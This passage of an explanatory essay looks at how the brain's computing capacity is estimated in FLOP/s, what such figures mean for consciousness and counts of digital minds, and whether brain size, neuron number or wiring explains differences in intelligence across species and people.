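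The theory measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ (phi), which is roughly how much a system's present state determines about its past and future beyond what its parts determine separately. To find Φ, one looks for the way of cutting the system into parts that makes the least difference. If some cut makes no difference, Φ is zero. This is true of a network whose signals flow only forwards, because its later units never affect the earlier ones.

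An ordinary computer might simulate every neuron in a brain, but its transistors would not be physically connected the way the neurons are. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch therefore expect it to have hardly any consciousness, whatever it says or does. A machine with physical connections like a brain's could have much more. The theory thus gives no special role to living tissue, and in some ways it is closer to the wiring view.

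Φ is practically impossible to calculate for anything as large as a brain. Even for the roundworm's 302 neurons, the number of ways to divide them into two groups is

2³⁰¹ − 1 ≈ 4 × 10⁹⁰,

more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The theory also has an odd consequence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a simple grid of logic gates, if large enough, would have a higher Φ than a human brain, even though it does nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted this and held that such a grid would be conscious, but most people would take the result as a reason to doubt the theory.

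In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued that integrated information theory cannot be tested by experiments that rely on what a system reports or does. For any network with loops, one can build a larger network without loops that gives the same outputs for the same inputs over a limited time. The theory implies that the first may be conscious and the second is not, but such experiments could not tell them apart because the two behave identically. Defenders reply that researchers can test the theory on people, whose reports they have reason to trust, and then apply it to machines. In 2023, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter that called the theory pseudoscience, though others thought the label unfair.

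### Seth's biological naturalism

The neuroscientist Anil Seth suspects that only living things can be conscious. He calls this view biological naturalism, a name Searle had used for his own. Seth thinks the brain constantly predicts the causes of the signals it receives, including those from inside the body. Its most basic job is to keep the body alive by controlling things such as temperature and blood chemistry, and he thinks emotions and moods are how that control feels. This regulation extends down to single cells, which have to keep rebuilding themselves, whereas a computer that simulates a metabolism doesn't keep anything alive.

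Seth also warns that people tend to assume intelligence and consciousness go together because they do in humans. For this reason, a fluent chatbot seems conscious while a program that predicts how proteins fold usually doesn't, even if both run on the same kind of chip.

Seth presents his account as plausible rather than proven. It may well be right about how animals came to have feelings, but it is less convincing as a claim about every possible mind. All the beings that people confidently call conscious are alive, but they also have neurons and evolved by natural selection, so we can't tell from these examples which of these features is necessary for consciousness.

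### Using the brain's capacity to count digital minds

None of these views supports calling a computer conscious if it matches a brain's capacity only by adding random numbers. Even Chalmers, whose view is the most favourable to machines, requires the right organisation, which random addition lacks. Tononi would look at how the computer's circuits connect, and Seth at whether it was alive.

The same is true of moral status. A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake how others treat it. Many philosophers think this depends on being able to feel pleasure or pain, and some think having desires might be enough. There is no evidence that the random adder can feel pleasure or pain, or that it has desires.

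Some researchers nevertheless use computing capacity to estimate how many digital beings could exist. Derek Shiller does this for the years up to 2050 in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He defines a digital mind as an AI system with enough of five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. He chose observable traits because nobody knows how to test an AI system for consciousness.

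His method is to estimate the world's total computing power for AI, multiply it by the share that might run digital minds, and divide by the amount that each mind needs. In his moderate scenario, AI chips could perform 6.16 × 10²³ FLOP/s in 2030. If 0.1% of that runs digital minds and each needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's figure for a brain, there is room for

6.16 × 10²³ × 0.001 ÷ 10¹⁵ = 616,000 minds at once.

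The result depends heavily on the unit. Shiller suggests that the parts of the brain needed for thought might take only a tenth of the total. He also considers Llama-2 7B, a small Meta language model with 7 billion weights. At two FLOPs per weight and 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, it needs 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

| Unit for one mind | FLOP/s | Room for digital minds in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
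| Whole human brain | 10¹⁵ | 616,000 |
| Parts of the brain needed for thought | 10¹⁴ | 6.2 million |
| Llama-2 7B | 1.4 × 10¹² | 440 million |

His figures for some other units contain slips. For Llama-3 405B, a much larger model, the same formula gives 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, but he lists ten times that. He gives a mouse brain 10¹² FLOP/s in one place and 7 × 10¹³ in another. Neither slip affects the three rows above.

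The calculation assumes that chips run at peak speed, which Shiller calls unrealistic, and that suitable software exists. The 0.1% share comes from a range of 0.001% to 10% whose ends, he admits, "aren't particularly principled". Carlsmith's wider range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would put the count anywhere from about 6,000 to 62 million. Carlsmith was estimating how much computing is enough to do a brain's tasks, so dividing by his figure gives the number of brain-sized workloads the chips could handle. Shiller's count also assumes that each workload would be one mind.

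Shiller separately estimated the number of digital minds from likely demand, by going through possible uses such as virtual friends, assistants and employees. His median estimate for 2030 was about 5 million, but the mean was 265 million because a few unlikely scenarios involve enormous numbers. He concludes that demand will probably limit the number of digital minds more than computing power does.

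In his scoring, how much computing an AI does often doesn't match how mind-like it is. He rates each use of AI from 1 to 3 on the five traits, squares the total and divides by 225, so that the maximum is 1. AIs that work as researchers score only 0.36, although he expects each to do ten years' worth of thinking per year. AI characters for role-playing games score 0.64 because they need steadier goals and personalities. The researchers would therefore use a lot of computation but have a weaker claim to being minds.

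### Neuron counts as a measure of moral weight

A related idea from debates about animals is to weight a creature's interests by its number of neurons. A mouse has about 70 million neurons and a person about 86 billion, so one person would count as much as about 1,200 mice.

Using neuron counts to compare how much different species can suffer has some appeal. Every animal that people think can feel has neurons, and having more of them may allow richer or more varied experiences. Researchers can count neurons objectively, while nobody can directly compare how much two species suffer. The results also often fit common intuitions, since insects rank far below mammals.

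An animal's total neuron count includes many neurons that may have little to do with feeling. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, and some 98% of them are in the cerebellum. A few people are born without a cerebellum and are still conscious. Counting only the neurons in the cortex would avoid this problem but would exclude animals such as octopuses, which have no cortex and may well feel pain.

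Making moral weight proportional to neuron count also has implications for humans that hardly anyone would accept. The five older women in one of the whole-brain studies would have counted for about a fifth less than the four men in the other. There is no good evidence that people with more neurons feel pain more strongly. Extra neurons might even help someone bear pain, for example by letting them understand that it will soon end.

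In a 2022 report for Rethink Priorities, the philosopher Adam Shriver argued against using neuron counts alone and suggested treating them as one of many inputs to an estimate. That seems reasonable for animals, whose neurons at least work in broadly similar ways.

It is hard to know what to count in a computer. An artificial unit does far less than a neuron, and the same chips can run one set of weights for many users at once. Shiller gives the example of one model, running on one group of chips, that acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people. He counts a hundred minds because he is interested in the roles AI systems play. But the number of units or operations would be the same whether there were a hundred minds, one or none.

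## Whether one number can stand for the brain's computation

When Carlsmith began his investigation, he thought people who talk about the brain's FLOP/s might share an agreed meaning he hadn't come across, but he came to doubt it. He found several different quantities that people easily confuse, and an estimate of one can be poor evidence about another.

His comparison with a steel bridge shows the problem. Someone who asks how many bricks are "equivalent" to the bridge might want enough bricks to carry the same traffic, to copy it girder by girder, or to build something the local masons know how to design. These are different numbers. For the brain, Carlsmith sorts the possible meanings into four groups:

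- the FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks by any method at all
- the FLOP/s needed to do them in a way that resembles the brain's
- the FLOP/s needed to do them with a system that people could actually find, through training or engineering
- the FLOP/s that a brain would have by some other analogy with engineered computers

If any method counts, there should be a minimum amount of computation that is enough for the brain's tasks. Studying brains won't reveal it, because a brain can show only that some amount is enough. The minimum is whatever superintelligent aliens would need for the same tasks. It also depends on memory, since a machine with unlimited storage could look up a ready-made answer for every possible input with hardly any arithmetic. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expects the brain to do at least some tasks almost as efficiently as possible, using most of its resources.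 If he is right, the brain is a better guide to the minimum than it seems, but Carlsmith didn't investigate this.

An estimate that requires a brain-like method has to specify how brain-like the method must be. Copying every molecule is presumably unnecessary. But a program could divide its work between two hemispheres, as a brain does, and use the most efficient method possible within each, however unlike a brain's. If that program counts as brain-like, the number is again an unknown minimum. Excluding it requires a stricter standard, and there is no obvious way to choose one. Rosa Cao, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, doesn't believe that any description of the computations a brain performs is privileged.

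Carlsmith also wants a definition of computing capacity to give the right answer for machines that people already understand. It should give 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a V100 chip, for example, which counting transistors does not. Nobody can check a definition against a brain in this way, because the brain's capacity isn't already known.

Anyone emulating a brain also has to choose how closely to copy it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that reproduces a brain's internal causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". The report describes which details are necessary as an unresolved question, so we also don't know how much computing an emulation needs.

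The most useful number for forecasting AI would be the computing power needed to match the brain with a system that engineers could find. But that number depends on people as well as on brains. It could fall from one year to the next without any change in brains, because better training methods and more data change what engineers can find.

Comparing the brain with a computer gives different estimates of its computing capacity depending on which part of the computer one compares. Christiano roughly estimated that a brain moves 10¹¹ bytes a second between nearby neurons and 10⁹ across longer distances. A V100 chip moves more on both counts, 10¹² to and from its memory and 3 × 10¹¹ to other chips, so by this comparison its 10¹⁴ FLOP/s might equal or exceed the brain's. Comparing memory gives a much higher figure for the brain. A V100 holds only about 3 × 10¹⁰ bytes, so storing the brain's synaptic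 strengths at one byte per synapse would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith hadn't checked the communication figures and gives them little weight. Even with better figures, the estimates would differ unless brains turned out to combine memory, communication and arithmetic in the same proportions as chips.

### How the total changes with the level of detail

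In a 2008 report, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at many levels of detail. According to Carlsmith, they estimated 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons and 10⁴³ FLOP/s for a model of the random behaviour of single molecules.

Other writers chose levels in between. Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher, estimated 10²¹ in 2015 by including computations that dendrites and other parts of a neuron might perform. The philosopher Paul Thagard got the same total from interactions between proteins. The neuroscientist Henry Markram put a real-time molecular simulation at 4 × 10²⁹. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025) proposes that neurons work in small spherical groups and calculates the brain's computing power in two ways.

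| What the estimate covers | Whose estimate | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10¹⁵ |
| Every neuron firing at its maximum rate | Ma and Guo | 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| A network of individual spiking neurons | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10¹⁸ |
| Everything the brain could store, processed 20 times a second | Ma and Guo | 6.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Dendrites and other parts of neurons | Dettmers | 10²¹ |
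| Interactions between proteins | Thagard | 10²¹ |
| The chemistry of metabolism | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10²⁵ |
| Molecules, in real time | Markram | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10⁴³ |

These totals differ by a factor of up to 10²⁸. They contradict one another if each is meant as the amount the brain computes, but not necessarily if each is meant as an amount that is enough to do the brain's tasks, because if 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, so is 10⁴³. The disagreement is about how much detail a model can leave out and still do what a brain does.

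In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, participants placed the necessary level of detail between spiking neurons and metabolism. People who attend such a workshop aren't a random sample of neuroscientists, and the computation required at those two levels differs by a factor of ten million. The requirement at a given level is also uncertain. Carlsmith points out that Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for spiking neurons doesn't seem to fit their own method, since 10¹⁵ components, each using 10 FLOPs per step at 1,000 steps a second, would require 10¹⁹ FLOPs a second.

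Agreement between estimates can also mislead. Dettmers and Thagard both got 10²¹, and so did a third writer who counted states of microtubules, the tiny tubes that help give a cell its shape. Each counted something different, so their estimates don't confirm one another.

Ma and Guo's lower range multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOPs per spike, roughly one for each synapse, and by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes a second:

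8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 10³ × 1,000 = 8.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁴ × 2,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

These firing rates assume that every neuron fires again as soon as it physically can, but the brain's energy supply keeps the average rate far lower. At one spike a second, the top of Carlsmith's range, the same formula gives only about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. There is some reason to use a maximum, since chip makers also quote peak speeds, but a chip, unlike the brain, can run near its peak on suitable jobs.

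Their highest figure starts from storage. They count the firing patterns that groups of neurons could produce, which gives up to 7.48 × 10¹⁸ bytes, and assume that the brain goes through all of it every 50 milliseconds. Each FLOP handles three 64-bit numbers, two going in and one coming out, so the rate is

7.48 × 10¹⁸ × 8 ÷ (3 × 64 × 0.05) ≈ 6.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

To get that much storage, they treat two patterns as different if the timing of a spike differs by the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. They concede that nobody knows the true limit for neurons. A spike lasts about a millisecond, and it is very hard to believe that any neuron could respond to a difference that much shorter.

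Ma and Guo think Landauer's limit supports their result. By their calculation, a brain computing at this rate would need at least 2.37 watts, and it spends about 3 watts on computing and communication. The rate would therefore be possible only if the brain were almost perfectly efficient, and the energy that a single spike releases suggests that it is far less efficient than that. Ma and Guo also say that the brain's computation should be measured in something other than FLOPS.

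Computers have already reached some of the totals in the table. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, is rated at 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is fast enough for Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking-neuron estimate but nearly 400 times too slow for Dettmers's. Zanichelli and colleagues report that large clusters of graphics chips have run simulations approaching the scale of a human brain, using simplified neurons. No one has yet shown that such simple neurons are good enough.

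### What a single neuron computes

Much of the gap between 10¹⁵ and 10²¹ comes from disagreement about single neurons. The simplest model, the point neuron, is a threshold unit like McCulloch and Pitts's. It can compute "and" and "or", but not "exclusive or" (one input or the other, but not both). Suppose the threshold is 2. For either input to fire the neuron alone, each connection needs a strength of at least 2. Both inputs together then add up to at least 4, so the neuron fires when it shouldn't.

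Real dendrites can get around this. *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a review, describes electrical pulses in dendrites that are largest when the input only just reaches the threshold and smaller when it is stronger, so either of two inputs can set off a pulse alone, but both together don't. Another review, *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, reports that the dendrites of a modelled human neuron could produce about 25 independent pulses of another kind at the same time, compared with 14 in a rat neuron. So one cell can do some things that people used to think required a network.

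A neuron with such abilities could still take little computation to imitate. Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy and now runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested a reason to Carlsmith. Dendrites form a branching tree, and each branch mostly adds up its own inputs and adjusts the result. A tree can't have more of these adjustments than it has inputs, which limits how much computation they can add.

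For example, take a point neuron with 1,000 inputs, and allow 1 FLOP per addition and 10 for the threshold. It costs 1,010 FLOPs. Now divide the inputs among ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and makes its own adjustment, and let the cell body combine the ten results:

10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOPs.

The branches raise the cost by only 11%. Even with one branch for every input, the cost would rise only about elevenfold.

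This argument assumes that the program adds up every input at every time step. Carlsmith's main estimate, however, counts only the synapses where a spike arrives. With 1,000 synapses each receiving one spike a second, an average of one spike arrives per millisecond, which takes 1 FLOP to process. If the program also has to update ten branches every millisecond, that adds 110 FLOPs. The same dendrites might therefore increase the computation by 11% or more than a hundredfold, depending on whether the program processes every synapse at each time step or only those where a spike arrives.

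Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to measure a neuron's complexity more directly. They activated the synapses of a detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, one kind of neuron in the cortex, in many different patterns. Then they trained artificial networks to predict the model's voltage and spikes.

To predict the model cell's responses accurately, the researchers needed a network with seven layers and 128 channels, or sets of similar units, in each. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' institute, equates this to about 600 to 900 point neurons for one cortical neuron. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, ion channels at synapses whose effect depends on the local voltage as well as the neurotransmitter. When the researchers removed that effect from the model cell, a network with a single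 hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith worked out what the seven-layer network costs to run. Its first layer takes in 1,278 synaptic inputs, and each channel looks at 35 time steps at once. Every millisecond, the network therefore performs

1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million

multiplications in the first layer and

6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million

in the other six. With an addition for each multiplication, the total is about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 86 billion neurons, it is

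2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.6 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s,

or 17,000 times the top of Carlsmith's preferred range.

That total could still be too low, because it leaves out learning and any biological detail missing from the model cell. But the reasons to think it too high are stronger. The multiplication counts every neuron as a layer 5 pyramidal cell, but only about 16 billion neurons are in the cortex. Counting only those would lower the total to 3 × 10²⁰.

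A smaller network might also make equally accurate predictions. Beniaguev and colleagues describe their result as an upper bound and released their data so that others could look for a smaller network. A model of the brain may not need such exact predictions, since real synapses are so unreliable.

A system can also be hard to predict without doing much useful computing. People use supercomputers to predict hurricanes, for example, but a hurricane can't run a supercomputer's programs. The researchers proposed testing how much a real neuron can compute by teaching it a task that a seven-layer network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that neurons do far more than simple models allow. Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could learn such a task.

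Carlsmith was cautious partly because the work was new and unpublished. It has since appeared in a journal, as *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), but the other objections still stand. The network also imitates a computer model of a neuron. Researchers can't yet record from all of a living neuron's synapses at once, so they can't check the model against everything a real cell does. Until they can, 10²¹ is better treated as a cautious allowance for what dendrites might do than as a measurement.

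### Bits stored and bits produced

A count of operations doesn't measure how much a brain can store. Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated this in 2015 from pairs of synapses in rat brain tissue where the same axon meets the same dendrite twice. Both synapses in a pair have the same history of activity, so in principle they should be equally strong, and the small differences in their sizes show how precisely a brain can set a synapse's strength. The team derived the figure of 26 levels, or 4.7 bits per synapse, from these differences. For 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that is about 59 to 590 terabytes. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), a paper on how much machine thinking the world's energy could support, misstates the 4.7 bits as 4.7 states, which would be only about 2.2 bits.

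The number of bits per synapse is a minimum, and neurons may also store information elsewhere, such as in the channels along their membranes. Eric Jonas, another of the experts Carlsmith interviewed, wasn't convinced by any argument for a limit on how much a neuron can store. The estimate also leaves out where each synapse leads, which takes up to 36 bits per synapse to record, far more than its strength does.

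However, a brain may not be able to use all 26 levels. Many spikes release no neurotransmitter, so one spike can't convey the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron. That might take a long series of spikes. Storage estimates also depend on whether they measure capacity or what has been learned. Ma and Guo's highest figure for capacity is more than 700 million times Byrnes's first guess of 10 gigabytes for what a cortex has learned. The brain's memory is therefore about as hard to estimate as its speed.

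The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister instead estimated the rate at which people make choices in what they do, and found it to be about 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information, which means the typist produces about 10 bits a second. At that rate, 80 years of behaviour would come to 2.5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or about 3 gigabytes.

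One objection to Zheng and Meister's figure is that it leaves out most of what the body is doing. A typist also keeps her balance, moves her eyes and guides each finger along a path, none of which shows up in the text. A measure that included the exact movement of every muscle would give a higher rate. The figure is reasonable for deliberate choices but less convincing as a limit on everything a brain controls.

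The figure also can't be converted into FLOP/s, because a short answer can take a lot of computation. A chess player who picks one of 32 legal moves conveys at most 5 bits, whether the move comes from an enormous search like Deep Blue's or from a beginner moving at random. Zanichelli and colleagues make the related point that a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style, but the diary contains far too little information to work out the state of the brain that produced it.

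### What a total is good for

An estimate in FLOP/s is most useful for Carlsmith's question of whether some amount of computing is likely to be enough. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used his estimates to investigate when people could afford to train various AI systems. A forecast like this needs a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. If the price of computing halved every two years, a tenfold error in the estimate would move the date by almost seven years, and going from the top of the table to the bottom would move it by almost two centuries.

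A total also helps people who have already decided how detailed an emulation should be, since they can use it to work out what size of machine they need. They still have to consider memory and the links between chips, which Zanichelli and colleagues say are now the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains.

Using the brain as a unit is riskier, as Shiller's count of digital minds showed. Sharma estimates that the world's data centres could perform about 1.8 × 10²¹ to 1.1 × 10²² FLOP/s of AI work in 2024. At the 10¹⁶ FLOP/s Sharma adopts for one brain, that is 180,000 to 1.1 million "brain-equivalents". The same data centres would equal only about 2 to 11 brains using Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s per brain.

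Sharma calls the unit a "deliberately rough yardstick" and says it doesn't show how many minds the hardware could reproduce. Some of the paper's conclusions don't depend on the figure chosen for a brain. If one energy supply could support 500 times as much computing as another, it could also support 500 times as many brain-equivalents, whatever the figure. But the number of brain-equivalents means little without a reason to prefer one figure over the others.

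The same applies when someone says that a computer has reached the computing power of the human brain. The claim can be true or false if they say which tasks the computer should be able to do, how closely it must copy the brain's way of doing them, and how much memory it has. If they give only a FLOP/s figure, no one can check the claim.

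## Whether size or wiring explains differences in intelligence

Some animals do better than others on tests of intelligence, and so do some people. To find out whether brain size or wiring explains these differences, researchers have compared species and scanned people who have taken mental tests. They have looked at whether bigger brains go with higher scores however they are connected, and whether brains of equal size but different wiring go with different scores.

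### Brain mass, with and without the body

Humans rank well below the top in brain mass. An adult elephant's brain averages about 5 kilograms, more than three times as much as a person's. Chimpanzees make tools and cows don't, although their brains are roughly the same size.

Large animals have large brains partly because they have large bodies to control. Dividing brain mass by body mass overcorrects for this, because some tasks, such as regulating breathing, take about as much brain tissue in a small body as in a large one. Larger species therefore tend to have smaller brains relative to their bodies. The brain makes up about a fortieth of body mass in both people and mice, and about a tenth in treeshrews.

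The encephalization quotient, or EQ, allows for this. Harry Jerison, who developed it in the late 1960s, compared an animal's brain with the brain one would expect in an average mammal of the same body mass. With both masses in grams, a standard version is

expected brain mass = 0.12 × (body mass)^(2/3)

EQ = actual brain mass ÷ expected brain mass.

For a 3-tonne elephant, the expected brain mass is

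0.12 × 3,000,000^(2/3) ≈ 2,500 grams,

so a 5-kilogram brain gives an EQ of 2. *Aging*, a review of what elephants can teach us about growing old, gives about the same value for living elephants. A person who weighs 65 kilograms has an expected brain mass of about 194 grams, so a 1,400-gram brain gives an EQ of 7.2. Humans have the highest EQ of any mammal.

If that person gained 30 kilograms, their EQ would fall to 5.6, though they would be no less intelligent. This doesn't invalidate Jerison's formula, which is for comparing species. But EQ also ranks some species oddly. Published values are about 1.9 for the red fox and about 1.4 for the gorilla.

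### Counting neurons instead

EQ counts every gram of brain equally across species, but the number of neurons in a gram can vary widely. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* reports that in five species of hoofed mammal, the cerebral cortex accounts for 67% of the brain's mass but only 15% of its neurons. The cerebellum accounts for 11% of the mass and 82% of the neurons. A gram of cerebellum therefore holds about 30 times as many neurons as a gram of cortex.

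Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found that the African elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but that nearly all of them are in its cerebellum. This may reflect the demands of sensing and movement. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* gives the elephant's cortex only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the usual human figure of 16 billion, even though it has twice the volume. Human cortex is therefore more densely packed by a factor of

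16 ÷ (5.6 ÷ 2) ≈ 5.7.

Humans have more neurons than elephants only if one counts the cortex and leaves out the cerebellum. One reason to count this way is that the cortex does much of the reasoning and planning. But the match between neuron count and intelligence is less convincing if researchers choose which region to count after seeing which one puts humans first.

Birds are a fairer test because few people expected them to do well. Crows and parrots have far smaller brains than monkeys, yet they use tools and solve problems that seem to require planning. *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* reports that the brains of parrots and songbirds (the group that includes crows) hold on average twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. The pallium, the part of the forebrain that contains the cortex in mammals, has as many neurons in some bird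 species as in some primates. According to *Bird brains*, a commentary on these findings, the need to stay light enough to fly probably favoured small, tightly packed neurons. Tight packing may also speed up processing, because signals travel shorter distances.

Birds also show that an intelligent brain doesn't need a layered cortex like ours. A bird's pallium groups its neurons into clusters. However, *NSF Workshop Report*, which covers research on animal intelligence, describes evidence that parts of the pallium process information in columns, much as the cortex does. The two layouts may therefore have some circuits in common.

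Brains with similar neuron counts can also be wired differently. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* finds that parrots and songbirds have similar numbers and densities of neurons in the pallium, but that parrots have a much larger relay linking the forebrain to the cerebellum. Parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum, compared with 0.98 in songbirds and 0.26 in mammals. Parrots and crows, which are songbirds, are both clever, so this difference in wiring doesn't show that either arrangement is better.

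The pilot whale is harder to reconcile with the idea that neuron number explains intelligence. In 2014, Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the neocortex of the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, holds about 37 billion neurons, nearly twice the highest average reported for the human cortex. Either pilot whales are far more intelligent than anyone has shown, or human intelligence depends on something besides the number of cortical neurons.

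The whale count may also be wrong. It is surprisingly high given that whales are close relatives of hoofed mammals, whose cortex holds few neurons for its size. Mortensen's team counted cells in small tissue samples and scaled up, and nobody seems to have checked the result by dissolving a whole whale cortex and counting the nuclei.

In a perspective article, Wack (2026) argues that differences between mammals come from architecture rather than scale. Wack proposes four levels of intelligence: rodent, primate, human and cetacean (the group that includes whales and dolphins). Each level has its own way of sending feedback through the brain. The article also describes a rule for the density of ion channels in the cortex that holds in nine out of ten mammal species. Humans are the exception, with fewer channels than the rule predicts, and Wack suggests that the energy saved goes to long-range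 connections. This would explain how a whale could have more neurons than a person without having a human kind of mind. But comparable tests of whales and people would be needed to show that the proposed levels correspond to real differences in ability.

### How well these measures predict animals' scores

In 2007, Robert Deaner and colleagues compared several measures of brain size with primates' overall performance in studies of cognition. Absolute brain size and the size of the neocortex predicted performance, but the encephalization quotient (EQ) did not. In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues tested self-control in 36 species, and absolute brain size again predicted performance better than brain size relative to body size.

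In one of MacLean's tests, an animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube that is open at both ends. The researchers then switch to a transparent tube, and the animal passes if it goes round to an open end instead of reaching straight for the food it can see. When Can Kabadayi and colleagues gave this test to ravens and other members of the crow family, the birds did about as well as great apes, whose brains are many times larger. Kabadayi's team suggested comparing neuron numbers instead of brain size, and the later counts in birds fit that suggestion.

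The number of neurons in the cortex or pallium is probably the best single predictor of intelligence across distantly related species, because it accounts for both why crows are clever and why elephants are not smarter than people. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* and Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* both favour it. It has less of an advantage among closely related species. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey of birds in which innovation correlated with absolute brain size, relative brain size and the number of neurons in the pallium. These measures tend to rise together within a group of similar animals, so it is hard to tell which matters.

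The tests are weaker evidence than the neuron counts. Reaching around a transparent tube is one narrow skill, and an animal that has met glass before may find it easier. If ravens and chimpanzees both pass almost every trial, the test can't show which is more intelligent. Innovation scores depend on what people happen to see wild birds do, and researchers can't give a pilot whale and a crow the same puzzle. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* uses a wider set of tasks, but also reports the objection that results linking brain size to ability depend on which variables researchers include.

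Comparisons between species can't isolate the effect of brain size or wiring on intelligence. A crow and a chimpanzee also differ in their neurons, senses, bodies and how they live. People are much more alike, and researchers can give thousands of them the same tests.

### Brain volume and test scores in people

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The general intelligence factor, or g, is a statistical measure of what scores on different tests have in common, and IQ tests measure it approximately.

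The correlation, r, is the usual measure of how closely two things go together. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise together perfectly. Its square is the share of the variation in one that can be predicted from the other. In 1991, the first study to compare IQ with brain size measured in living people by magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) found a correlation of 0.51 in healthy men. That would mean brain volume predicts about a quarter of the variation in IQ, but the study included only 20 men.

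Later studies mostly found weaker links. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 194 separate samples with more than 26,000 people. In healthy people, the correlation between brain volume and IQ was 0.24, so volume predicts about 6% of the variation in IQ.

A correlation of 0.24 is too weak to predict any one person's IQ accurately. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would be expected to score 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 points above average. If you picked two people at random and guessed that the one with the larger brain had the higher IQ, you would be right about 58% of the time.

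The estimated correlation between brain size and intelligence depends on which studies researchers include and how they combine them. Pietschnig and colleagues repeated the analysis for up to 432 combinations of choices they considered reasonable, such as including only adults or only the best tests. Every combination gave a positive correlation, from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters of the estimates were no higher than 0.26. Reported correlations had also shrunk over the years, and unpublished ones averaged 0.21, compared with 0.25 for published ones. This suggests that researchers were more likely to report strong links, so Pietschnig and colleagues treat their summary estimates as upper limits.

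Gignac and Bates (2017), in *Brain volume and intelligence*, argue for a correlation between brain volume and intelligence of about 0.40, or 16% of the variation. They used only healthy adults and corrected for samples in which IQ varied less than it does in the general population. A study of university students would underestimate the link, just as height is a poor predictor of who does best among professional basketball players because nearly all of them are tall. The corrected correlation also rose with the quality of the intelligence test, from 0.23 with fair tests to 0.32 with good ones and 0.39 with excellent ones. A poor test adds noise to people's scores, which hides part of any real link.

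When Pietschnig and colleagues made the same choices with more studies, they found a correlation of 0.34, or 11% of the variation. They confirmed that excellent tests give a higher correlation than good ones, 0.31 against 0.19 before correction. Fair tests gave 0.33, which doesn't fit the pattern, but only 563 people had taken them. Gignac and Bates seem right that poor tests understate the correlation, but the larger set of studies doesn't support one as high as 0.40. The evidence best fits brain volume predicting between 6% and 11% of the variation in intelligence.

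It's also unclear why volume matters. The obvious explanation is that larger brains have more neurons. Astral Codex Ten speculates that a brain has to store more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in several, and that more neurons would reduce interference between concepts. But the post's author knew of no study that checked whether people with higher IQs have more neurons, and the usual method of counting them requires dissolving the brain.

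Pietschnig and colleagues think the correlation they found between brain volume and intelligence is too small for neuron number to be a likely explanation of differences between people. Their conclusion depends on volume being a good guide to neuron number, which it wasn't among the five older women whose neurons researchers have counted. *The uniqueness of the human brain* describes three studies of the human cortex that each found neuron numbers varying by 100% or more from person to person, in one case from 7.2 to 14.4 billion. Nobody has the data to say whether neuron number has a stronger link with intelligence than volume does, or hardly any.

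### Fibre bundles and test scores

Researchers can't map every synapse in a living person, but they can trace the larger bundles of nerve fibres. Water moves more easily along these fibres than across them. Diffusion MRI measures this movement, and software uses the measurements to draw the bundles' likely routes as lines called streamlines.

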